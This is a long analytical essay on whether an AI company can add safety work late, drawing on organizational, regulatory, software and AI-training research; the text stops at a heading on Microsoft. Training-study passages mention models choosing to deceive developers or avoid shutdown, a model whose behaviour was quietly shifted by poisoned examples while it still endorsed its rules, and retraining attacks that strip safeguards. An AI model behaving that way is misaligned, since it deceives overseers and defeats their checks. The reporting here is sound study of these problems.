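Baron and colleagues had no records of which employees left, so they looked at who remained. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with six months or less at the firm was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years was about 4.6 points lower. These differences held even among firms with similar recent turnover. The researchers concluded that the longest-serving employees left at disproportionately high rates, though they call this analysis exploratory.

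Losing these people seems to have reduced revenue. Among 54 firms with complete data, those with higher turnover had slower revenue growth. For a firm on course for revenue of about $16 million, the results imply that ten extra percentage points of turnover would mean about $3 million less revenue two years later.

Some changes disrupted firms more than others. Firms that switched from the star or commitment model to a mixture that fitted none of the five models had clearly higher turnover than firms that kept their original model. Moving to bureaucracy was less disruptive for firms that began with the engineering model or a mixture. The one firm that moved from star to bureaucracy had some of the highest turnover in the study. A single firm is very weak evidence, but the case is relevant because late safety work usually introduces formal procedures, such as required tests and written approvals,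 to employees who joined before those procedures existed.

Firms that were bureaucratic from the start had fairly low turnover, which surprised Baron and colleagues because Silicon Valley engineers were known to dislike bureaucracy. The founder of one such firm wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and set up systems suited to a far larger company. The researchers suspect that founders like her hired people who were ready for a more formal workplace. If safety rules work the same way, adopting them early attracts people who accept them, and a company that waits must impose them on people who may have chosen it for its lack of rules.

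### Failure and market value

In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006), Hannan, Baron and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001 to see whether changing the model threatened their survival. They compared changing the model with hiring an outsider as chief executive, which they expected to disrupt a firm without overturning employees' basic understanding of what kind of place it was.

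The failure analysis covered 154 firms, of which 28 failed. Those 28 closed, disappeared without a trace, or sold themselves on terms that observers regarded as a failure. The market value analysis covered the 42 firms that went public after entering the study. The table compares firms that had made each change with firms that had made neither.

| Change already made | Risk of failure | Monthly growth in market value |
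|---|---|---|
| New employment model only | 3.3 times as high | About 5 points lower |
| Outside chief executive only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both | 3.1 times as high | About 3 points lower |

These estimates are imprecise because so few firms failed. For firms that changed only their employment model, the published results are compatible with a risk from 1.2 to 9 times as high. The effect on market value may also be smaller than Hannan and colleagues suggest. They calculate that after three years, a firm that kept its model would be worth about 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that changed. But in their equation, part of any gap closes each month, and allowing for this reduces the ratio to about 3.6. Changing the model had no clear effect on whether a firm went public or on its value at the end of its first day of trading.

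In principle, a better organizational model could help a firm more than the change itself hurts it. Hannan and colleagues looked for specific changes that left firms better off and found almost none, although many of the groups they compared were very small. Even a large sample could miss the main benefit of late safety work, which may never be reflected in a firm's share price.

### Whether the firms were already in trouble

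Firms do not change their employment models at random. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who summarized the research for Stanford's business school, that firms often changed how they managed employees in order to cut costs. Interviews with founders and chief executives also suggested that some changed under pressure from investors when money was short. A firm that is running out of money is more likely to fail whether or not it changes its employment model.

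The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that firms changed their models because they were already in trouble. They counted only failures that came after the interviews, so the failures could not have caused the changes. In the turnover study, the effect remained after they accounted for layoffs, financial or legal turmoil and the departure of executives. Hannan and his coauthors add that if firms with new models had hidden problems, investors should have valued them less on their first day of trading, but investors did not.

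These checks make it unlikely that earlier trouble explains the whole result, but it could explain part of it. The researchers did not know exactly when each model changed, and they could not find revenue figures for about a third of the monthly records. The change itself may therefore raise the risk by less than threefold.

This is encouraging for a company that waits until it has caught up and then changes, because it would be changing while it was doing well. A company that changes only when a scandal or a cash shortage forces it to would be more like the firms in the study.

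### Imprints that change

Firms can move away from their founding conditions and still avoid failure. The employment model had changed at 75 of the 156 firms for which the Stanford researchers had the necessary interviews. Only 28 firms failed in total during the study, so at least 47 of the 75 that changed avoided failure in that time.

It is less clear how deep such changes go. *Adaptation or Persistence?* followed eight young ventures and found that they often changed specific features of their organization, usually in small and short-sighted steps, while their founders' underlying ideas about how to organize changed much less. An AI company could similarly add a safety committee, new tests and new job titles while everyone still assumes that the launch date comes first, which would make these practices superficial even if nobody intended that.

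Later events and leaders can also reshape an imprint. *Why Firms Perform Differently in Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016) examines both the socialist origins of Chinese state-owned firms and their later restructuring during the country's economic reforms. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (2020) draws on close observation of a social venture whose founders left early to trace how the remaining staff and new leaders carried the original imprint forward as it evolved. Replacing a founder therefore gives a company a chance to change its priorities, but the old ones can persist after the founder leaves.

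Researchers cannot yet explain well why some imprints last and others fade, so nobody can predict how firmly a particular company's early priorities will hold. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, used company archives to study the German optics manufacturer Zeiss from 1846 to 1990 because so little was known about how founders imprint their companies. *Conditional Endurance* (2026) still describes the mechanisms behind long-term durability as under-specified.

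### Direct evidence on safety

Few studies connect a firm's origins or age to its safety record. According to *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?*, earlier research had found higher death rates at smaller work sites but had not directly tested whether a firm's age affects safety. New firms tend to be small, so a simple comparison of young and old firms can mix the effects of age and size.

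HR Law Canada's *CEOs who experience natural disasters are more likely to lead safer workplaces* (2026) describes a study linking chief executives' formative experiences to workplace safety. If the link is causal, a company could become safer by choosing a different leader, without undoing its whole history. The article also lists finances, regulatory enforcement and corporate governance as key influences on workplace safety, and all three can change long after a company's founding.

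### What a late starter has to change in its staff

The three dimensions from the Stanford project give a rough way to judge how disruptive late safety work might be. For example, a company could hire prominent safety researchers on the same terms as its other scientists, with hard problems and a lot of freedom. This changes none of the three dimensions, so it should not drive many employees away, but it also gives the researchers no say over releases.

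Giving them that say means adding formal control, which changes one dimension. If the Stanford results carried over exactly, turnover would rise from about 7% to 11% a year, which most companies could manage. Turnover would come closer to the 21% figure if the company also began choosing recruits for their caution and stopped relying on large launch bonuses to keep people. An entrenched safety practice probably requires the formal control and some of the other changes.

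Promotion may be harder to change than hiring. At a company that has always rewarded speed, most senior managers got there by launching products quickly, and they decide who joins them. New safety staff will notice whether anyone who delays a launch for a good reason ever gets promoted. So a company that invests in safety late may have to hire some senior safety managers from outside, or promote people it would previously have passed over.

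Some departures would help, because they open positions and remove people who joined mainly for the speed. But the company cannot choose who leaves. The longest-serving engineers often know the most about how its models were built and where they tend to fail, which a new testing team needs to know. Losses also add up quickly. Baron and colleagues calculate that 57% of an original group remains after four years if 13% leave each year, but just under 30% if 26% leave each year.

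It may also matter who announces the change. In the turnover study, there was weak evidence that a new model drove away more people under a firm's first chief executive than under a later one. The drop in market value was also somewhat larger when a firm changed its model without hiring an outside leader, though the risk of failure was about the same. The researchers suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the person who made the original bargain with them breaks it. A founder who defers safety is in that position, having recruited people to win a race and later asking them to slow down. Telling recruits from the start that priorities will change once the company has caught up might soften the reaction.

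## Studies of late adopters and of what makes a policy real

A company that struggles to change whom it hires and promotes can still write a safety policy and appoint someone to run it. Researchers have studied city governments, hospitals and chemical companies that adopted a policy late, to see why they did so and what changed afterward. A few have looked at what makes staff start following a policy they had long ignored.

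### How a policy stays on paper

Organizational researchers use the term decoupling for a gap between a formal policy and daily work. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, procedures and job titles to satisfy the law, professional bodies or public opinion. These make an organization look responsible and help it answer a charge of negligence, whether or not they improve the work.

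The expected procedures often suit the work badly. Enforcing them strictly would waste time and money, and checking how often staff followed them would create a record of failure, so managers find it easier to keep the policy and stop looking closely. In Meyer and Rowan's account, managers hand the work to professionals whom nobody inspects, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. Boards, accreditors and government agencies often cooperate, because accepting credentials at face value is less trouble than inspecting.

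None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in such organizations generally act in good faith and solve problems informally. They took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good overall.

They expected policy and work to be closely linked mainly where outsiders can easily judge the output. A customer can return a faulty machine part, but it is much harder to tell how well a school has taught its students. AI safety work is more like teaching, because a careless testing team can look as successful as a careful one until something goes wrong.

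Meyer and Rowan also considered organizations that admit their present arrangements do not work and promise reform. They called this only a partial solution, because an organization that promises a proper structure later concedes that its current one is not legitimate. Similarly, an AI company that promises to invest in safety once it has caught up may win some patience, but critics can quote the promise as an admission that its current investment is inadequate.

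### Early and late adopters

The best-known evidence on timing comes from the spread of civil service rules among American cities between 1880 and 1935. These rules required cities to hire and promote staff on merit instead of political connections. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) found that where the law did not require the rules, they spread gradually and the reasons for adopting them changed. A city's own characteristics predicted early adoption but not late adoption, which suggests that early adopters had problems the rules could solve. Tolbert and Zucker argue that later cities adopted the rules because people had come to regard them as part of a proper city government.

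Tolbert and Zucker studied only why cities adopted the reforms, so a city that adopted them late to look respectable might still have hired on merit afterward.

In *Customization or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used survey answers and archival records from more than 2,700 US hospitals to study total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving how an organization works. They examined how closely each adopter's version matched the standard pattern among earlier adopters, and how this conformity related to the hospital's efficiency and its legitimacy, meaning how far outsiders accepted it as a properly run hospital.

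Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own problems and became more efficient, while later ones tended to adopt the standard version and gained legitimacy. AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Customization or conformity?*, lists the researchers' prediction that greater conformity would go with lower efficiency and reports strong support for their overall argument.

The researchers also expected a hospital's contacts to have opposite effects depending on when it adopted. An early adopter allied with other adopters would learn from them and depart further from the standard version, while a late adopter with the same contacts would copy the standard version more closely. An AI company that starts safety work late could likewise have excellent access to the leaders' methods but use them mainly to produce similar documents. Borrowed tests might then miss dangers particular to its own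 product, such as those of a chatbot that posts publicly on a social network.

However, late adopters differ from early ones in more than timing. Suppose quality management would cut costs by 8% at half of all hospitals and by 2% at the rest, and the hospitals with the most to gain adopt it first. Early adopters will save four times as much as late ones, even if both work equally hard. When researchers measure results, late adopters have also had less time to learn. Neither study assigned adoption dates at random, so neither can show that a particular hospital or city would have done better by starting earlier.

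A company that defers safety work still needs it, because its models may be as dangerous as anyone's once it catches up. It therefore has more to gain from real safety work than a typical late hospital had from quality management.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The chemical industry offers a larger test of whether companies carry out a safety program they adopt under public pressure. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a safety program called Responsible Care and required every member company to take part.

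King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe an industry association's program with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, including practices for pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. Companies had to have certain procedures and specialists, but they set their own targets. One practice required continuing reductions in waste of no specified size, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

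King and Lenox tested the program using the reports that US factories must file with the government on their toxic chemical releases. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each plant's releases with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

The firms that took part in 1990 tended to be large, well known and dirtier than similar firms. In the simplest comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. Total toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members did not. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the program drew attention to the companies outside it. Membership may also have shielded some careless companies, since outsiders could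 no longer easily tell them from careful members.

A second analysis compared each firm or plant with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between members and non-members. The gap in improvement was then no longer statistically significant. This estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the period, so it is the study's closest test of late adopters. King and Lenox found that late entrants did not significantly change their performance after joining. But few firms joined late, as membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

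King and Lenox also caution that if members reported their releases more carefully than other companies did, they would have looked dirtier at the start than they really were, and their progress could have looked slower than it was.

### Objections and later tests

The most detailed criticism came from Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They pointed out that companies choose whether to join, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution might join to get help, which would make the program look worse than it is. Companies already planning to cut pollution might join because membership would require little extra of them, which would make it look better.

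King and Lenox estimated changes in plant size partly from a production figure that plants reported to the government. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found this figure so unreliable that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80. With noisy data and few companies changing their membership, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

Their solution relied on the fact that whole companies join the program, while pollution happens at individual plants. Local pressure in New Jersey, for example, might push a company to clean up its plant there and make joining the program more attractive. If the company joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of membership by comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the program. The method fails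 if the company uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana, but that would make the program look better than it was.

An early version of the analysis covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and in several versions of the test it raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. The program improved a small group of plants, but a much larger group got worse. In the final version, which used a more careful test and covered 3,278 plants, the researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%.

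However, in a separate study, the same two economists estimated that membership cut a plant's likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. That could explain why the same companies carried out the accident-prevention part of the program and neglected the pollution part. If so, a late starter in AI would be more likely to act on dangers to its own business, such as the theft of its models, than on dangers that mostly threaten other people.

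King and Lenox suspected that the program needed "informed outsiders" who could inspect companies and expose or punish the bad ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) similarly lists free riding and adverse selection among the main challenges to self-regulation. Adverse selection here means that a program tends to attract companies that want to hide poor performance. From 2005 the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor, which let researchers test part of King and Lenox's idea.

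*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison of 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

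Certification may have come too late to make much difference. By 2002, only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required, down from 87% in the late 1980s, according to Quality Digest, a trade magazine. An auditor who confirms that a company obeys the law will not change much. The auditors also examined management systems, and a company can have an orderly system with unambitious targets.

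### When companies keep their promises

Closer attention from a regulator may be enough to make a policy real when an outside certificate is not. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied US industrial plants that had to obey the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves, under a policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants kept the promise.

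Plants were more likely to keep a promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel distinguish between general surveillance and a specific threat. A company that makes a promise to escape an immediate penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed, while regular inspections give it a continuing reason to keep its word. An AI law that only required companies to publish a safety policy would not create this kind of scrutiny.

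Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promise. This is discouraging for late starters, because the companies with the most catching up to do were the least likely to do it voluntarily.

These results are correlations. Regulators do not choose at random whom to watch, and plants that volunteer to police themselves may differ from others in ways the records do not capture, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the surveillance.

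### Randomly assigned inspections

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) avoided most of this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had assigned at random. In industries with high injury rates, the agency listed eligible workplaces and randomly picked some to inspect. The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Because the selection was random, the inspected employers should not have been more careful or more dangerous than the others to begin with.

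Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues measured injuries through claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees hurt on the job. Using claims matters because an inspection can make an employer record injuries more completely, which would make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

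They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival. With 409 pairs of workplaces, they could have missed a small effect on these, and how much injuries fell is also uncertain. But in 2023 the same three researchers reported a similar result from a federal program that assigned some inspections at random. An inspection in that program reduced serious injuries by about 9% over the next five years.

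This is the strongest evidence that outside pressure can change safety at an established company. The inspected employers became safer even though their staff, habits and managers were already in place. The Stanford studies of young firms suggest that changing a company's basic approach to its employees is costly, but some safety improvements, such as putting a guard on a saw, evidently do not require that change.

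The experiment shows less about how the improvement happened. Employers may have started following rules they already had, adopted new ones, or repaired the hazards the inspector pointed out. The experiment also tested the effect of an inspection rather than of starting safety work late, so it cannot show whether a late starter eventually becomes as safe as a company that began early.

Workplace inspectors have advantages that someone inspecting an AI company would lack. They can see an unguarded machine, apply detailed rules and impose a fine. Experts still disagree about how to test an AI model for some of the most serious dangers. Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to count and compare, which they can't do with a catastrophe that has never happened.

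### Empty policies that became real

Change can also begin inside an organization. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal system for dividing its budget. At first the system was mostly for show, and senior officials still distributed money through informal judgment and personal relationships. But the agency needed people to run the system, so it hired trained specialists.

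The specialists believed in the system they had been hired to run. As their numbers and seniority grew, they gained enough influence to make the agency use it for real decisions. Tilcsik concluded that decoupling can undermine itself, because an organization that wants a convincing facade has to recruit people who may take it seriously.

An AI company that hires safety researchers mainly to improve its reputation could change in the same way, but only if the researchers stay long enough to gain influence and the company does not replace them with people who are content to write reports.

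Tim Hallett (2010) spent two years at an elementary school in an American city and observed a much more abrupt change. The school had official standards for holding teachers accountable, but teachers ran their classrooms as they liked. A new principal began to monitor classrooms closely and insisted that teachers follow the standards. Hallett called this recoupling, meaning that policy and daily work came back together.

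The principal made the policy real, but the teachers were distressed and confused about what their job now required. Many came to remember the old arrangement as orderly and effective, and they organized against her. They resisted partly because nobody had enforced the standards for years, and they had built their working lives around that freedom. Engineers at an AI company could react similarly when a new head of safety starts enforcing a rule that was always in the handbook.

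Each of these studies follows one organization, so neither can show how often empty policies are later put into practice. They suggest that a superficial practice is sometimes better than none, because it gives a determined employee or manager something official to enforce. But this helps only if the policy contains real obligations. For example, a new head of safety can enforce a written rule that no model ships before testing ends, but can do very little with a promise to take safety seriously.

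## Studies of adding safety late to software and AI models

A company that starts late still has to do the technical work, even if its staff are willing and its regulator is attentive. If making a finished product safe takes far more work than building it safely, commitment alone cannot remove the disadvantage of delay. Software engineers have argued for fifty years about how large this disadvantage is. More recently, researchers have begun to measure it in AI models by adding safety measures at different stages of training.

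### Whether late fixes cost more

In 1976, the software engineer Barry Boehm reported that the longer a fault stays in a program, the more it costs to fix. Boehm's 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, used data from large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, where the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before customers received the program. The usual explanation is that other work builds on the mistake. Changing one sentence in the requirements, the statement of what a program must do, can mean changing hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests.

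The evidence that software problems become much harder to fix the longer they are left is thin. If AI safety followed that pattern, deferring it would almost always be a bad choice. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every citation for the effect led back to Boehm's book or related work. One later paper listed nine sources, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and several of the others used invented examples.

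Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time to the minute and, for each defect, recorded the stage at which it entered the program and the stage at which they removed it.

A typical coding mistake took 10 minutes to fix in the first review and 13 minutes in system testing, when a team tries out the whole program. The times were 11 and 13 minutes for design mistakes, and 13 and 24 minutes for mistakes in the requirements. The only statistically significant increase was a threefold rise for planning mistakes that remained until developers tested individual parts of the program.

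These projects were small, with half lasting 61 days or less and half having six people or fewer. All of them used a disciplined method for catching mistakes early, which came from the institute where two of the researchers worked. The data stop at delivery, whereas a company that starts late on safety has to fix products that people already use. The study shows that a steep penalty is not universal, but it doesn't rule one out for a large AI company.

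Boehm's claim and these results can both be right, because the cost of a fix depends mainly on how much other work relies on the mistake. In an example from Menzies and colleagues, early errors in an aircraft carrier's basic design may be too expensive to correct, but engineers can revise the software for its radar displays much later if they have clearly defined how it connects to everything else. They also cite a missile defense system with a million lines of code, where design changes took only about twice the effort of other changes. Boehm credited its developers with removing the main design risks early.

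An AI company can fix some safety problems late more easily than others. If a filter that screens a chatbot's answers works badly, engineers can replace it without touching the model. Restricting access to the model weights is much harder at a company where every researcher can copy them, because years of tools and habits may depend on that access. This is path dependence, in which early choices make some later ones harder.

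### How Android became safer without a rewrite

A software project's programming language is one of the hardest choices to reverse, because all the code depends on it. Programmers wrote much of Google's Android operating system in C and C++, which let a faulty program read or write parts of a device's memory it should not touch. Attackers can exploit these memory errors to take control of a phone. According to the Android Open Source Project's undated documentation page *Memory safety*, these errors account for over 60% of Android's high-severity security vulnerabilities.

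Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these mistakes by checking the code before it runs. Google could not realistically rewrite all of Android, so it concentrated on using Rust and other safer languages for new code. Google (2022) reported that by Android 13, about 21% of new code in C, C++ and Rust was in Rust, and that nobody had yet found a memory vulnerability in the roughly 1.5 million lines of Rust.

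The effect on Android as a whole was large. Memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 about five years later, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities dropped from 76% to 24% over six years, according to a repost of an earlier trade article, *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%*. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time, Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google in *Rust in Android*.

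An example shows how this can happen while most of the old code stays in place. Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden flaws. Each year engineers find and fix a fifth of them, while new code adds another 200, so the total stays at 1,000. If new code is written in the safer language and adds no flaws, the same rate of repair reduces the total to 800 after one year and about 330 after five.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. This comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release. Google also used other defenses during this period, so Rust may not explain the whole decline.

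The change also seems to have saved time. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than similar C++ changes, and engineers had to reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google did not assign the languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work programmers chose to do in Rust. Still, engineers are more likely to keep up a safety practice under deadline pressure if it speeds up their daily work, and such a practice could help a company escape a capability trap.

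Android is good evidence that a company can make a deep technical change late, as Microsoft also did with its security program. But the method works gradually, and Android's users relied on the more dangerous code in the meantime. It also works only if engineers keep extending or replacing the product. AI models fit that condition well, because companies regularly train new ones.

### Safety during and after pretraining

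Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most safety training happens in this second stage, so it is already a late addition. Studies from 2024 found that the effects of this safety training were often limited to the first few words of a response and that further training on harmless material could wear them away. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites these studies as background.

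In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues moved much of the safety work into the first stage of training. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than a frontier model has. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so that software could later steer the model away from answers likely to contain the tag.

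All the models then went through post-training that included examples of refusals. At that point they looked about equally safe, almost never complying with harmful requests. The researchers then trained them on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. Afterward, the model with ordinary pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.4% for the model with the full set of safety measures.

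One comparison in the study is close to a direct test of putting off safety work. When the researchers used the warning tags from pretraining onward, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. When they introduced the tags only in post-training, it complied with about 30%. But pretraining uses far more text, so the early version was probably also trained on many more tags, and the gap may reflect the amount of safety data as well as its timing.

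A company can also keep a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

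A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, worked about as well as filtering at first. But the filtered models held up better when the researchers tried to undo each safeguard by training the models on the missing biology. They resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), over ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking.

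Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in text they were given, which could include web pages if a model had a search tool. No defense in the study withstood an attack that combined such text with further training. The retraining attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power.

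Filtering training data may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the effect was weaker in smaller models.

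Removing harmful text does not reliably make a model behave well, though. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the safest web pages, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, more than the model trained on ordinary web text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which appears in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Even for knowledge, filtering can fall short because a model can infer harmful information from safe text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that models trained only on safe medical text could still learn to answer harmful medical questions.

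### How late in training is too late

These experiments support introducing safety measures before post-training, but not necessarily at the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues took most of the measures from *Safety Pretraining* and introduced them at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens.

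With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the safest models. After extra training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. When the researchers used the warning tags to steer the model's answers, starting immediately worked best. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so the study could not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. But more data did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing itself matters.

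Introducing safety measures early did not make the models less capable. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model with safety measures from the start averaged 37.2%, and the one that added them 60% of the way through training averaged 35.6%. This weakens one argument for deferral, that early safety work would hold back capability.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence for late starters in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about dangerous AI, so they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well to the training data. They tested their 6.9-billion-parameter models on thousands of written scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers wanted, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

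Before post-training, a model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and one trained with added synthetic documents throughout chose it 9% of the time. The team also tried adding documents only at the end, in one billion tokens of extra training after the usual 550 billion. This late version used about a tenth as many synthetic documents but did nearly as well after post-training, choosing the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained with them throughout.

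A company with an existing model could add the documents without repeating the full training run, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. However, the study tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The team also lacked the resources to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance.

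Late additions can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested a similar method on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for sending out trading ships. The charter sometimes required choosing a more expensive ship. They then trained the model on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

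When the researchers changed just 164 of those examples to favor profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The altered model still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its rules would not have revealed the change. A company that adds safety documents late therefore has to make sure its later training rewards the behavior those documents describe. That may require both its safety team and the teams that train its models to be useful to change their work.

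Other experiments differ on how much safety a model loses in later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), adding safety data near the end of pretraining reduced this loss. A model with about a billion parameters lost 10.5 percentage points with the safety data and 25.3 points with ordinary web text, although the two versions started from different levels of safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety gains from post-training alone survived a second round of training for helpfulness in agents, which are models that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Safety added in post-training is therefore not always easily lost, and a company that starts late would have to test how well its own safety training lasts.

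A company may also be able to copy safety from another model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a safety-pretrained model as a teacher for an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model. After further training on mathematics, the student stayed safer than a similar model that had received only safety post-training. The student also kept more of its general ability than the teacher had. A late starter could use this method to avoid a new pretraining run, but only if someone has already trained a suitable teacher and is willing to share it.

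### What a late starter can retrofit

Putting off safety work creates extra engineering, and the amount varies with the type of work. For an AI model, it depends mostly on which stage of training the company has to repeat.

| Safety work | When a late starter can add it | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | At any time | Examples of misuse |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Next round of post-training | Test questions and example answers |
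| Documents about good AI behavior | Extra training on an existing model | A saved copy of the model from before post-training |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Next full pretraining run | Expert-labeled data and a tested filter |
| Records of training, use and incidents | Only from the day recording begins | Logging systems |

The first three rows support the case for deferral, because a company can do this work on a model it already has. Removing dangerous knowledge takes longer, but the penalty ends when the company trains a replacement. The penalty continues if the company has published the model's weights because, as with stolen weights, it cannot recall the copies when it trains a safer version.

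Waiting for the next training run also works only if the preparation is complete when that run begins. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and took about a day and a half to run. But it relied on an existing collection of documents and test questions about biological threats, which, together with related material, had cost more than $200,000 to create. A large AI company can easily afford that, but experts need time to write and label such material. A company that starts looking for experts when pretraining begins may not have a filter ready until the following model.

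Records are the hardest to add later, because a company can't log events that have already happened. Menzies and colleagues could test Boehm's claim only because developers had recorded their defects as they worked. The raw data behind many of the older claims is no longer available. Google had a smaller problem of this kind with its one Rust near miss, when crash reports that did not clearly show the cause slowed the response. Google has since fixed the reports, but that helps only with later crashes.

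An AI company could need last year's logs to find out whether criminals had misused its model, or a list of its training data to trace a dangerous behavior to its source. If the company keeps old model weights, researchers can run new tests on them, but they can't learn from the weights alone what users did with the model. A company that plans to hire most of its safety staff later would therefore need someone to decide from the beginning what to record and how long to keep it.

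## Companies where late safety work took hold

Microsoft, Alcoa, Korean Air and the owners of American nuclear power plants all had established products and habits when they began to take safety much more seriously. Decades have passed since then, long enough to see whether the new practices outlasted the people who introduced them. All four are well known partly because they improved, so the sample is biased toward success.

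### Microsoft before and after 2002

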